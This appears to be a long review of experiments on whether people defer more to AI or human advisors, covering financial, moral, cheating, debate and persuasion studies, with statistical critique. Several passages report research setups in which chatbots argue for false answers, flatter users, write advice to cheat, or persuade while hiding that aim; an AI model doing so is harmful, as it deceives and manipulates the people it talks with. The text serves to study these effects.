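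Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison online in 2024, with 87 German speakers in the analysis. This time everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. The raw difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7 points, which was statistically significant but less than half the estimate from the bank branches. Better matching may have removed part of the original effect, but the participants and setting had also changed. The descriptions still weren't quite parallel, because one group read about a "real" bank advisor and the other about advice that came only from a machine.

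The researchers also report that involving a banker raised customers' payoffs by 45%, which exaggerates the benefit because the figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of each payoff. A failed investment paid nothing, and the drop from €100 to nothing is very large on a logarithmic scale, so a few avoided defaults can produce a large percentage increase. Across all three groups, the average potential payoff fell from about €115 before the advice to €111 after it, partly because both the AI and the banker advised against the loan that would have paid the most.

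Before they learned who would advise them, the online participants guessed on average that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69%, and a banker using an AI 76%. Adjusting for the last two guesses hardly changed the result. Yang and colleagues conclude that customers followed the banker because a human made them feel more secure, especially when they were unsure of their own decisions. Among the less certain participants, those with a banker reported more "emotional trust", meaning they felt comfortable relying on the advisor.

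That explanation is plausible but not well established. Participants reported their feelings after making their decisions, so following the advice may have made them feel more comfortable with it. In the branches, a banker's involvement had an estimated effect of 21 points on riskier loans and 9 on safer ones. The researchers took this difference as a sign that people want reassurance when they are uncertain, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

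## Moral advice from a chatbot or a human advisor

Yang and colleagues could check their advisors' recommendations against what borrowers later did. Nobody can check moral advice that way, so experiments on it, such as those on dismissing a teacher, can test only whether people defer more to a chatbot or to a human advisor.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran such a test within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and some of its answers favoured the sacrifice while others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind, and each participant read one, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

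Participants then judged one of two cases. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In the switch case, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up from May 2023 that used only the footbridge case and two of the original answers, one for pushing and one against. Some participants read the whole answer, while others read only the sentence containing the recommendation, without the reasons. The analysis covers 1,269 people.

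| Advice and label | Approved of pushing, advised to push | Approved of pushing, advised not to | Influence of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasons, moral advisor | 75% of 169 | 18% of 165 | 57 points |
| With reasons, ChatGPT | 70% of 166 | 27% of 166 | 43 points |
| Without reasons, moral advisor | 78% of 166 | 19% of 122 | 59 points |
| Without reasons, ChatGPT | 77% of 180 | 23% of 135 | 54 points |

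The last column is the first percentage minus the second. It would be 0 if everyone ignored the advice and 100 if everyone followed it. The group sizes are inferred from the paper's totals and test results.

The advice had a large effect under both labels, and the majority sided with it in every row. No group judged the case without advice, so the experiment can't show how much each recommendation contributed. The advice to push probably changed more minds, since most people ordinarily disapprove of pushing.

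### A direct test of the gap

Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had about as much influence as the moral advisor, but their tests were poorly suited to detecting a difference. They compared approval across the four groups advised to push, and separately across the four groups advised not to. Neither test showed a significant difference (p = 0.36 and p = 0.19).

A label that weakens advice should lower approval of pushing among people advised to push and raise it among people advised not to. When the advice included reasons, the ChatGPT label lowered approval by about 5 points in the first group and raised it by about 9 in the second. Either change alone could be due to chance, but together they amount to a loss of about 14 points of influence, which separate tests of the two kinds of advice don't measure.

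A direct test compares the two influences, which makes it a difference of differences:

gap = (human label: for − against) − (ChatGPT label: for − against)

Its standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) ÷ n over the four groups, where p is the share who approved and n is the group's size. The paper doesn't report this test. From the table's unrounded figures, the human label's advantage is 13.6 points with reasons (95% interval 0.5 to 26.7) and 5.2 points without reasons (−8.1 to 18.5). The average is 9.4 points (almost exactly 0 to 19).

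The first experiment did compare the two labels directly. In the footbridge case, the advice had an effect of 55 percentage points with the human label (72% against 17%) and 38 points with the ChatGPT label (63% against 25%). Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as "almost the same" under both labels, although the 17-point gap only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Across the two footbridge experiments combined, the human label's advantage is about 15 points (interval roughly 4 to 25) when only advice with reasons is counted. That figure probably overstates the case for a difference, because it leaves out two results that fit less well. The gap was smaller when the advice had no reasons, and in the switch case ChatGPT had slightly more influence than the human, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.62).

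None of these results supports the idea that people overtrust AI in particular. The best estimates are that people followed the human moral advisor somewhat more than ChatGPT. Even when the advice came without reasons, ChatGPT is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 8 points.

The labels may explain part of the human advantage. "Moral advisor" suggests someone whose job is to give moral advice. The researchers introduced ChatGPT as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human", which suggests imitation and doesn't mention moral expertise.

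### Dropping people who forgot their advisor

After giving their judgement, participants had to identify who had advised them and what the advice was. Following a plan registered in advance, the researchers analysed only people who answered both questions correctly. In the first experiment, that left 767 of 1,851 people, or 41%.

The rule is sensible because someone who never noticed the word "ChatGPT" can't respond to it, and including such people makes the label's effect seem weaker than it is for those who read it. But the researchers excluded people after the experiment had already affected them. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they are no longer comparable if different kinds of people are then excluded from each.

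Suppose the advice sways 40 of 100 people whether it is labeled as coming from a human or a chatbot. Everyone given the human label remembers who the advisor was. Of those given the chatbot label, 20 people who ignored the advice also forget where it came from, and the researchers exclude them. The advice then appears to have swayed 40 of 80 people, or 50%, so the chatbot looks more persuasive than the human even though the label didn't change how many people the advice swayed. If the 20 who forgot had been people the advice swayed, the chatbot would look less persuasive instead.

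The questions also differed between labels. In the questionnaire printed with an early version of the first paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), people in the ChatGPT groups were offered "chatbot" as an answer, while the others were offered "moral advisor". One answer may have been easier to recognise than the other.

In the follow-up, exclusions appear to have been uneven across groups. Of the remaining participants who read reasons, 335 had been advised to push and 331 not to push. Of those who read no reasons, 346 had been advised to push and 257 not to push. If the researchers assigned equal numbers of people to each kind of advice, the imbalance in the group without reasons would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. People who read a bare recommendation not to push therefore probably failed the questions more often, perhaps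 because a single sentence was easy to misread or forget.

The paper reports that the groups were similar in age and gender. But that check combined people advised to push with people advised not to, so it couldn't reveal a difference between them. The imbalance was about equal whether the advice was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from the moral advisor. That is mildly reassuring for comparing the two, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people dropped out under each label.

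A better approach is to analyse everyone in their assigned group and also report the result for people who passed the questions. The first analysis measures the effect of showing someone a label, whether or not they notice it. If the two results differ, readers can see that the conclusion depends on who was excluded.

### Advice without reasons

The follow-up gives little evidence that chatbots' influence depends on their ability to produce arguments for almost any position. Adding reasons changed the influence of the moral advisor's advice by an estimated −2 points (95% interval −15 to 10) and the influence of ChatGPT's advice by −11 points (−24 to 3). Reasons could have increased the moral advisor's influence a little, but they are unlikely to have increased ChatGPT's substantially.

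Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice, whoever gives it, because it offers relief from a painful choice. The published version, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer this relief. The caution is appropriate because the experiment didn't measure relief or include an easier choice for comparison.

The researchers also argue that people justified their choice after making it. Participants rated ChatGPT as less of a moral authority than the human advisor (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet among people who followed advice that included reasons, those who saw it attributed to ChatGPT found it more plausible (4.31) than those who saw the same text attributed to a human (3.79). The researchers think that people who couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority persuaded themselves that its argument was good.

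A simpler explanation is that people who doubt a chatbot's authority may follow its advice only if they find the text convincing, whereas some people will follow a moral advisor on trust. The people who followed ChatGPT would then rate the advice higher even if nobody rationalised anything. The researchers reject the idea that plausibility came first because it would mean that random assignment had failed. But random assignment doesn't ensure that the groups are comparable once the analysis is restricted to people who followed the advice. Among all participants who read reasons, the difference in plausibility was much smaller, at 3.95 against 3.76, which fits both explanations.

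The first experiment also asked people what they would have decided without advice, and 80% said they would have made the same judgement. But people advised to make the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway than people advised against it. The two groups would have given similar answers if they had been right about what they would have decided. This difference appeared whether the advice was attributed to a chatbot or a human advisor, so people underestimated the influence of both.

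In the footbridge case, participants discounted some of the moral advisor's influence, but the corresponding change for ChatGPT was not significant. People may find a chatbot's influence harder to notice, but Krügel and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two results.

### Advice to cheat

The footbridge experiments used text written by ChatGPT under both labels, so they can show the label's effect but not whether a chatbot writes more persuasive moral advice than a person. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) varied both the text and what people knew about its origin, and measured behaviour that affected people's pay.

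Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. One in ten was paid 50 pence for each point reported, up to £3 for a 6. Honest reports of a fair die should average 3.5, so the researchers could tell how much each group lied on average, though not which participants lied.

Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them to be honest or to cheat. Other people had written half of these texts, and a few of those writers would earn £3 if a reader followed their advice. GPT-J, a small open-source language model, wrote the rest after further training on the human texts.

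In all, 1,817 people took part. Some learned whether a person or an algorithm had written the advice they read. Others read that there was a 50% chance of each. A final group read no advice and reported an average of 3.99.

| Average reported die roll | Source disclosed | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to cheat, written by AI | 4.62 | 4.60 |
| Advice to cheat, written by a person | 4.59 | 4.59 |
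| Advice to be honest, written by AI | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| Advice to be honest, written by a person | 3.88 | 3.93 |

Three of the disclosed averages are calculated from the paper's regression results.

Advice to cheat raised reports by about 0.6, worth 30 pence, whether an AI or a person wrote it. Advice to be honest had no clear effect. Leib and colleagues think that people tempted to lie welcome an excuse, and that an AI can provide one as well as a person can. Consistent with this, participants rated lying as more justifiable after reading advice to cheat (41 out of 100) than advice to be honest (28), with no significant difference between AI and human advice. They also assigned AI and human advisors about the same share of responsibility for what they reported.

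### Separating the text from the label

When the source was hidden, all readers had the same information about who might have written the advice, so any difference between the AI and human texts must come from the texts themselves or from chance. For advice to cheat, that difference was 0.01. When the source was disclosed, the labels differed as well as the texts, and the difference was 0.03. The estimated effect of the label is therefore about 0.02, if a label affects both kinds of text equally.

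This works only if readers in the hidden groups can't recognise AI writing, since otherwise they would in effect label the text themselves. To check, Leib and colleagues asked people to guess the author, with a chance of a £1 bonus for a correct answer. Almost exactly half (401 of 803) guessed correctly.

The estimated effect of the AI label is close to zero but imprecise. The 95% interval, calculated from the paper's standard errors, runs from reports about 0.4 lower with the AI label to about 0.4 higher. The advice to cheat raised reports by only about 0.6, so the label could still have an effect about two-thirds as large as the advice's.

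The difference of differences used for the footbridge case also applies here. With the source disclosed, the gap between reports after advice to cheat and after advice to be honest was 0.17 larger for human advice than for AI advice (interval −0.24 to 0.58). As in the footbridge experiments, the estimate suggests that human advice had slightly more influence, but here the difference could easily be due to chance.

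Part of the imprecision comes from the design. Isolating the label's effect by subtraction involves four groups, each with its own random error, while showing the same text under two labels involves only two. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large with four groups as with two. But the four-group design meant that Leib and colleagues never had to mislead anyone about who wrote the advice, whereas the moral advisor in the footbridge experiments was fictitious.

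The similarity of the AI and human texts is less informative than it looks, because GPT-J learned from the human texts and the researchers then screened both kinds for clarity, grammar and length. In Leib and colleagues' study, 79% of the AI texts passed screening, compared with 57% of the human texts promoting honesty and 65% of those promoting cheating. Screening makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes differences that real users would encounter. GPT-J is also far weaker than current chatbots, whose advice might be more persuasive than an ordinary person's.

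### When the text and the label pull in opposite directions

Researchers can use false labels to show every text under every label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Each participant was told either that all the texts they saw came from humans or that all came from an AI, regardless of the real source.

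In the second experiment, 500 participants preferred the AI's writing but rated advice lower when it was labeled as AI-written. AI-written advice scored 4.05 out of 5 for quality and human-written advice 3.46, a difference of 0.59. Advice scored 3.91 with the human label and 3.60 with the AI label, a difference of 0.31. A study that compared honestly labeled AI advice with honestly labeled human advice would have found the AI ahead by about 0.3, and might have wrongly concluded that people prefer advice from machines.

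The participants only rated the advice, and the selection of texts was unusual because GPT-4 had been told to sound human and the researchers chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human-like. In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect on quality ratings. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the 931 people in that experiment for failing to recall their instructions, which left 268 with the AI label and 218 with the human label. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page with a matching icon, and the share who failed this check fell from 31% to 17%.

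### Everyday dilemmas and real advice-seekers

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and helping others, rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In their first study, participants read the same AI-written advice, attributed to either a language model or a human philosopher. The researchers report that participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by both.

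In another of their studies, participants used a chatbot that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendations. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, which matches the footbridge result, but absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether each response seems good enough. If so, people may accept recommendations without reasons because there is less to object to, rather than because they will accept anything.

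Other experiments find similar influence from AI and human advisors. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as an expert's did. Both kinds of advice had more influence on people who worried more about making mistakes, but their influence was unrelated to trust in AI, which suggests a general readiness to defer.

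Unlike the footbridge experiments, two projects recorded participants' judgements before giving them advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets discussed dilemmas with a human or robot advisor that recommended minimising deaths. The median judgement moved from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale in both groups. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that people often abandoned their first choice when the advice opposed it, and that AI and human advice had comparable effects.

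As with Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, there is more evidence of lower trust in AI than of its advice having less influence. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 people. Participants trusted human moral advisors more than artificial ones, especially when the AI's advice was utilitarian (aimed at the best overall outcome). *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same preference among 6,896 people in 12 countries, but they still tended to move their judgements toward the AI's advice.

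## Live conversations with a chatbot or a person

In most of the experiments described so far, participants couldn't question the advice, which was a number, a recommendation or a short text. Someone who consults a chatbot can object to its answer or ask for more detail, and its replies may be better or worse than a person's. Several recent studies have used live conversations. In some, participants talked to a real chatbot or a real person, so both the source and the messages differed. In others, everyone talked to the same chatbot and only the label it was given differed.

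### Advisors that were wrong every time

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor argued for the answer the researchers had assigned, whether or not it was correct.

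The advisor built a track record over the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is a switch rate, which Shaw and Nave could not measure directly.

In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model and the participants were 671 undergraduates. Participants in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, and those in Experiment 2 did not. In Experiment 3, participants were randomly assigned to receive this feedback or not, and either to have conversations or to see only a one-line hint, which read "The correct answer is" followed by the advisor's answer.

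| Experiment and format | Feedback | Switched, advisor right four times before | Switched, advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one that participants felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. This difference explains much of the drop in switching in Experiment 3.

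People who received feedback relied much less on an advisor that had been wrong four times, but without feedback the advisor's record made no detectable difference. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants who disagreed with the advisor and received no feedback still switched to its answer more often when it was true (81% of the time) than when it was false (48%). But having resisted a false answer did not make them warier on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

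The 61% in Experiment 1 is the best evidence of overreliance in these three experiments, because those participants had just learned that the advisor was wrong four times out of four. But the advisor's influence was smaller than that figure suggests. People were so unsure of their first answers to the last question that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance.

The results without feedback are harder to judge. Participants in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer in which they had 95% confidence on average. But across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they had good reason to listen to an advisor unless they knew that the advisor was worse.

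An AI's bare answer had much less influence than a conversation. Across Experiment 3, 17% of participants adopted the wrong answer after a hint and 42% did so after a conversation. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", while people in conversations read only that they would talk to an advisor. Still, if people deferred to advice simply because it came from an AI, the openly labeled hints should have had more influence. In the footbridge experiments, adding reasons to a recommendation made no clear difference, but those participants read one fixed answer and couldn't argue with it.

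### The same questions with human advisors

Experiment 4 added human advisors and switched the AI advisor to GPT-5. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults in the United States and analysed the decisions of 263. The rest acted as advisors, each arguing for an assigned answer that was often not the one they had chosen themselves. All decision-makers received feedback, and the advisor was right in either two or all four of the first four conversations. The instructions referred to each advisor only as "an advisor", without identifying it as a person or an AI.

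| Share whose final answer matched the advisor's | AI advisor | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| All five questions, including those on which they already agreed | 83% | 65% |
| First question, if they disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| Last question, advisor right four times before | 90% | 51% |
| Last question, advisor right twice before | 55% | 45% |
| Last question, advisor arguing for a true answer | 78% | 65% |
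| Last question, advisor arguing for a false answer | 63% | 33% |

The headline comparison, 83% against 65%, measures agreement with the advisor rather than switching, because in two of the first four conversations the advisor defended the participant's original answer. The gap in switch rates is larger. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, the group sizes imply that about 71% of people switched after talking to the AI and 48% after talking to a person.

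Nearly half of the people who talked to the AI had been due to talk to a human, but the platform couldn't find them a partner within three minutes. Leaving them out did not change the result.

The experiment shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than ordinary people who were new to the questions. It doesn't show that participants trusted its advice because it came from an AI, since the AI and the human advisors wrote different kinds of messages. The AI's messages were about four times as long (a median of 237 characters, compared with 56), although both kinds of advisor took about half a minute between messages. The AI used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, and people did in 13% of theirs. Even when people had a true answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall), compared with 5% for the AI.

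Some of the human advisors also argued half-heartedly. Human advisors openly gave up their assigned position in 6% of conversations, while the AI never did so in 702 conversations. In 9% of conversations, the human advisor never argued for the assigned answer, and when this happened in a disagreement, the other person almost never switched answers. A small part of the gap between the AI and human advisors therefore exists because some participants never received the intended advice.

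### Mistaking a person for an AI

Participants' beliefs about their advisor are more informative about trust in AI. At the end, 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly, while 53% of those who had talked to a person thought it was an AI. Among those who had talked to a person, 51% of those who thought it was an AI switched, compared with 47% of those who thought it was a human. Both rates were well below the 71% for people who had talked to the AI, which suggests that believing an advisor is an AI is not enough to explain the higher rate.

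This suggests that the AI persuaded people through what it wrote, but the evidence is limited. With about 60 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly ±18 percentage points, so the study could have missed a belief effect as large as many of the label effects in earlier sections. Participants also formed their beliefs after reading the messages. An advisor who wrote well may have seemed more like an AI and also been more persuasive, which would make the belief look influential even if it wasn't. Other differences between the two groups could hide a real effect.

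One result does look like a difference in trust. A perfect record raised the AI's switch rate by 35 percentage points compared with a mixed record, but the human advisors' rate by only 6. Participants estimated that AI and human advisors with perfect records had made mistakes about equally often, yet rated the AI more reliable, at 5.4 out of 7 against 4.3. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to perform more consistently, and so treat past success as better evidence about the next answer. They also suggest that the human advisors' poor explanations made their good records less convincing. Someone who has been right four times but can't say why may have been lucky. Deciding between these accounts would require human and AI advisors with the same records and the same messages.

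The AI's greater influence did not make people more accurate. On the last question, both kinds of advisor were right about half the time. Among people who talked to the AI, 78% of those who started with a wrong answer corrected it, but only 37% of those who started with a right answer kept it. If the two groups were equally large, their final accuracy was about 58%. The same calculation for human advisors gives 66%, because their false claims persuaded far fewer people. The difference between 58% and 66% could be due to chance.

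### Long messages and expert persuaders

Ordinary people may be a weak comparison for a modern language model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a person. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

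| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the AI's was still about 4 points higher.

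The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters'. The AI's influence fell by 4.2 points, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters shrank to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

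Random assignment makes this good evidence that length, speed or both caused the AI's advantage over the debaters. The limits cut the number of factual claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two studies, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims. This link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, so it can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

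However, matching length would not necessarily close the gap in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Even when its replies were short and slow, the AI was about as persuasive as coached debaters, whose effect was roughly twice that of ordinary people. Its messages must have had other strengths that most people's lack, such as better facts or arguments. A study that matches only length can therefore still compare a skilled persuader with an unskilled one.

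In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence. The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

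Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask whether they thought it was. Like Experiment 4, these experiments compare what AI and people write. They don't test whether people would give the same words different weight depending on whether they came from an AI or a person.

### Better ratings without more influence

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) truthfully told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a person. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 150 of the 572 participants served as advisors.

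| | ChatGPT | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Advisor's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | n/a |
| Advisor affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | n/a |
| Advisor suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | n/a |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | n/a |

Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and its advice as better. Each difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants advised by ChatGPT gave an estimated £2.50 less than those advised by a person. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages, runs from about £8 less to £3 more, so a modest difference is possible but a large one is unlikely.

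This is the reverse of the pattern among Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, who rated the AI's advice lower but followed it about as often.

People could have followed the advice closely and still produced the donation result, because ChatGPT and the human advisors suggested almost the same amount on average. The donation plans participants stated before the conversation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Advisors who mostly approved of people's plans gave them little reason to change. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but with real users it suggested giving far less. A weight of advice (WOA) for each person would measure reliance better than the average donation, but two-thirds of the human advisors never named an amount.

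The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment had instructions to persuade people to give, while ChatGPT in this study had instructions only to discuss the decision. That may be why only the first AI changed donations.

Participants also did not always believe truthful labels. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed that it was an AI, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed that their advisor was human, even though the instructions promised that the study involved no deception. Only 60% of the advisors thought that they were advising a person.

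Such doubts make any effect of the label look smaller. Suppose that believing an advisor was an AI lowered a person's donation by £5, and nothing else about the advisors mattered. Everyone in the ChatGPT group believed their advisor was an AI, but so did 36% of the human group, so the average donations would differ by only 64% of £5, or £3.20. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses after excluding people in the human group who didn't believe their partner was human, and again found no difference in donations. But people who believe that a partner is human may differ from those who don't, or may have had better conversations, so this check has the same weakness as Krügel and colleagues' exclusion of people who forgot their advisor.

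### Telling people that a chatbot is a chatbot

Using the same chatbot in every group removes differences in length, speed and quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this with 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). The study took place in July 2026, the week before an EU rule took effect that requires chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade people and to hide this aim.

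Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with the AI label. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference under 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and an equivalence test showed the label's effect was within that bound. The estimated effect in their main model was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This is much stronger evidence that the label had no meaningful effect than a non-significant difference alone, such as those in many of the experiments in earlier sections.

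But the label gave people almost no new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who had seen no label, 30% remembered seeing one. The experiment shows that labelling an AI makes little difference when people already recognise it as one. It can't show whether people would have responded differently to a human, because no group believed it was talking to one.

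The third group's attitudes shifted by only 6.3 points. Those participants learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which the conversation itself had not revealed, and its influence fell by about half. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a similar but smaller effect. In their experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A warning that it was biased against the participant's party reduced its influence by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

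Milder warnings may have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested four versions of a flattering chatbot on 2,610 participants. One had no banner, and another had a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The other two added warnings, for example that it might agree with people even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

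### Presenting the chatbot as a person

To test whether people defer to AI in particular, researchers need some participants to believe that the same messages come from a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran such a test with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. A language model argued against the belief in two rounds of conversation. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The label made no significant difference.

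The instructions never said that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result stayed the same when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

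Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. This one overstates the evidence about the label, because the model that predicted the data less well also included the chatbot's conversational style and several combinations of label and style with the type of belief. The figure is evidence against all of these together.

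A later experiment found that a chatbot was clearly more persuasive when it was labelled as human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with people about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Some participants knew that it was an AI. Others read that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human labels, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine.

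The main doubt about this result is that the researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group for suspecting that their partner wasn't human, a check that nobody in the AI group could fail. The excluded people may have been more sceptical in general, in which case leaving them out made the human label look more persuasive than it was.

About 180 people remained in the human-label group, so the effect of leaving out the 87 can be roughly estimated. If the 87 had not changed their minds, including them would reduce that group's average drop from 13 points to about 9, close to the AI group's 7. If they had moved as much as the AI group did, the average would be about 11, and most of the difference would remain. The result is therefore suggestive, but it depends on people whose answers the main analysis left out.

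Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally, or because attitudes to AI had worsened between the two studies. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. The chatbot was also made to write in a human style, which made it less polite, whether it was presented as an AI or a journalist. People may have found this stranger in an AI, although Boissin and colleagues found no sign that the label changed the effect of a human style.

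### Written arguments with an author's label

Written messages are easier to pass off as human than live chatbots are. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the argument as generated by an expert AI model, labeled it as written by a human policy expert, or gave no label. The two labels were well matched, since both described the source as an expert trained in US policy. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it.

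The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 larger. The AI label is therefore unlikely to have made the arguments much more persuasive than the human label, and it may have made them somewhat less persuasive. Among people who believed the label, the estimated shift was 1.8 points smaller with the AI label, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

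The comparison with no label is more informative here than in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, because the AI label changed what most people believed about the author. The share of participants who thought that an AI had written the argument was 31% without a label and 95% with the AI label. Yet the two groups' shifts differed by only 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0). The experiment took place in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

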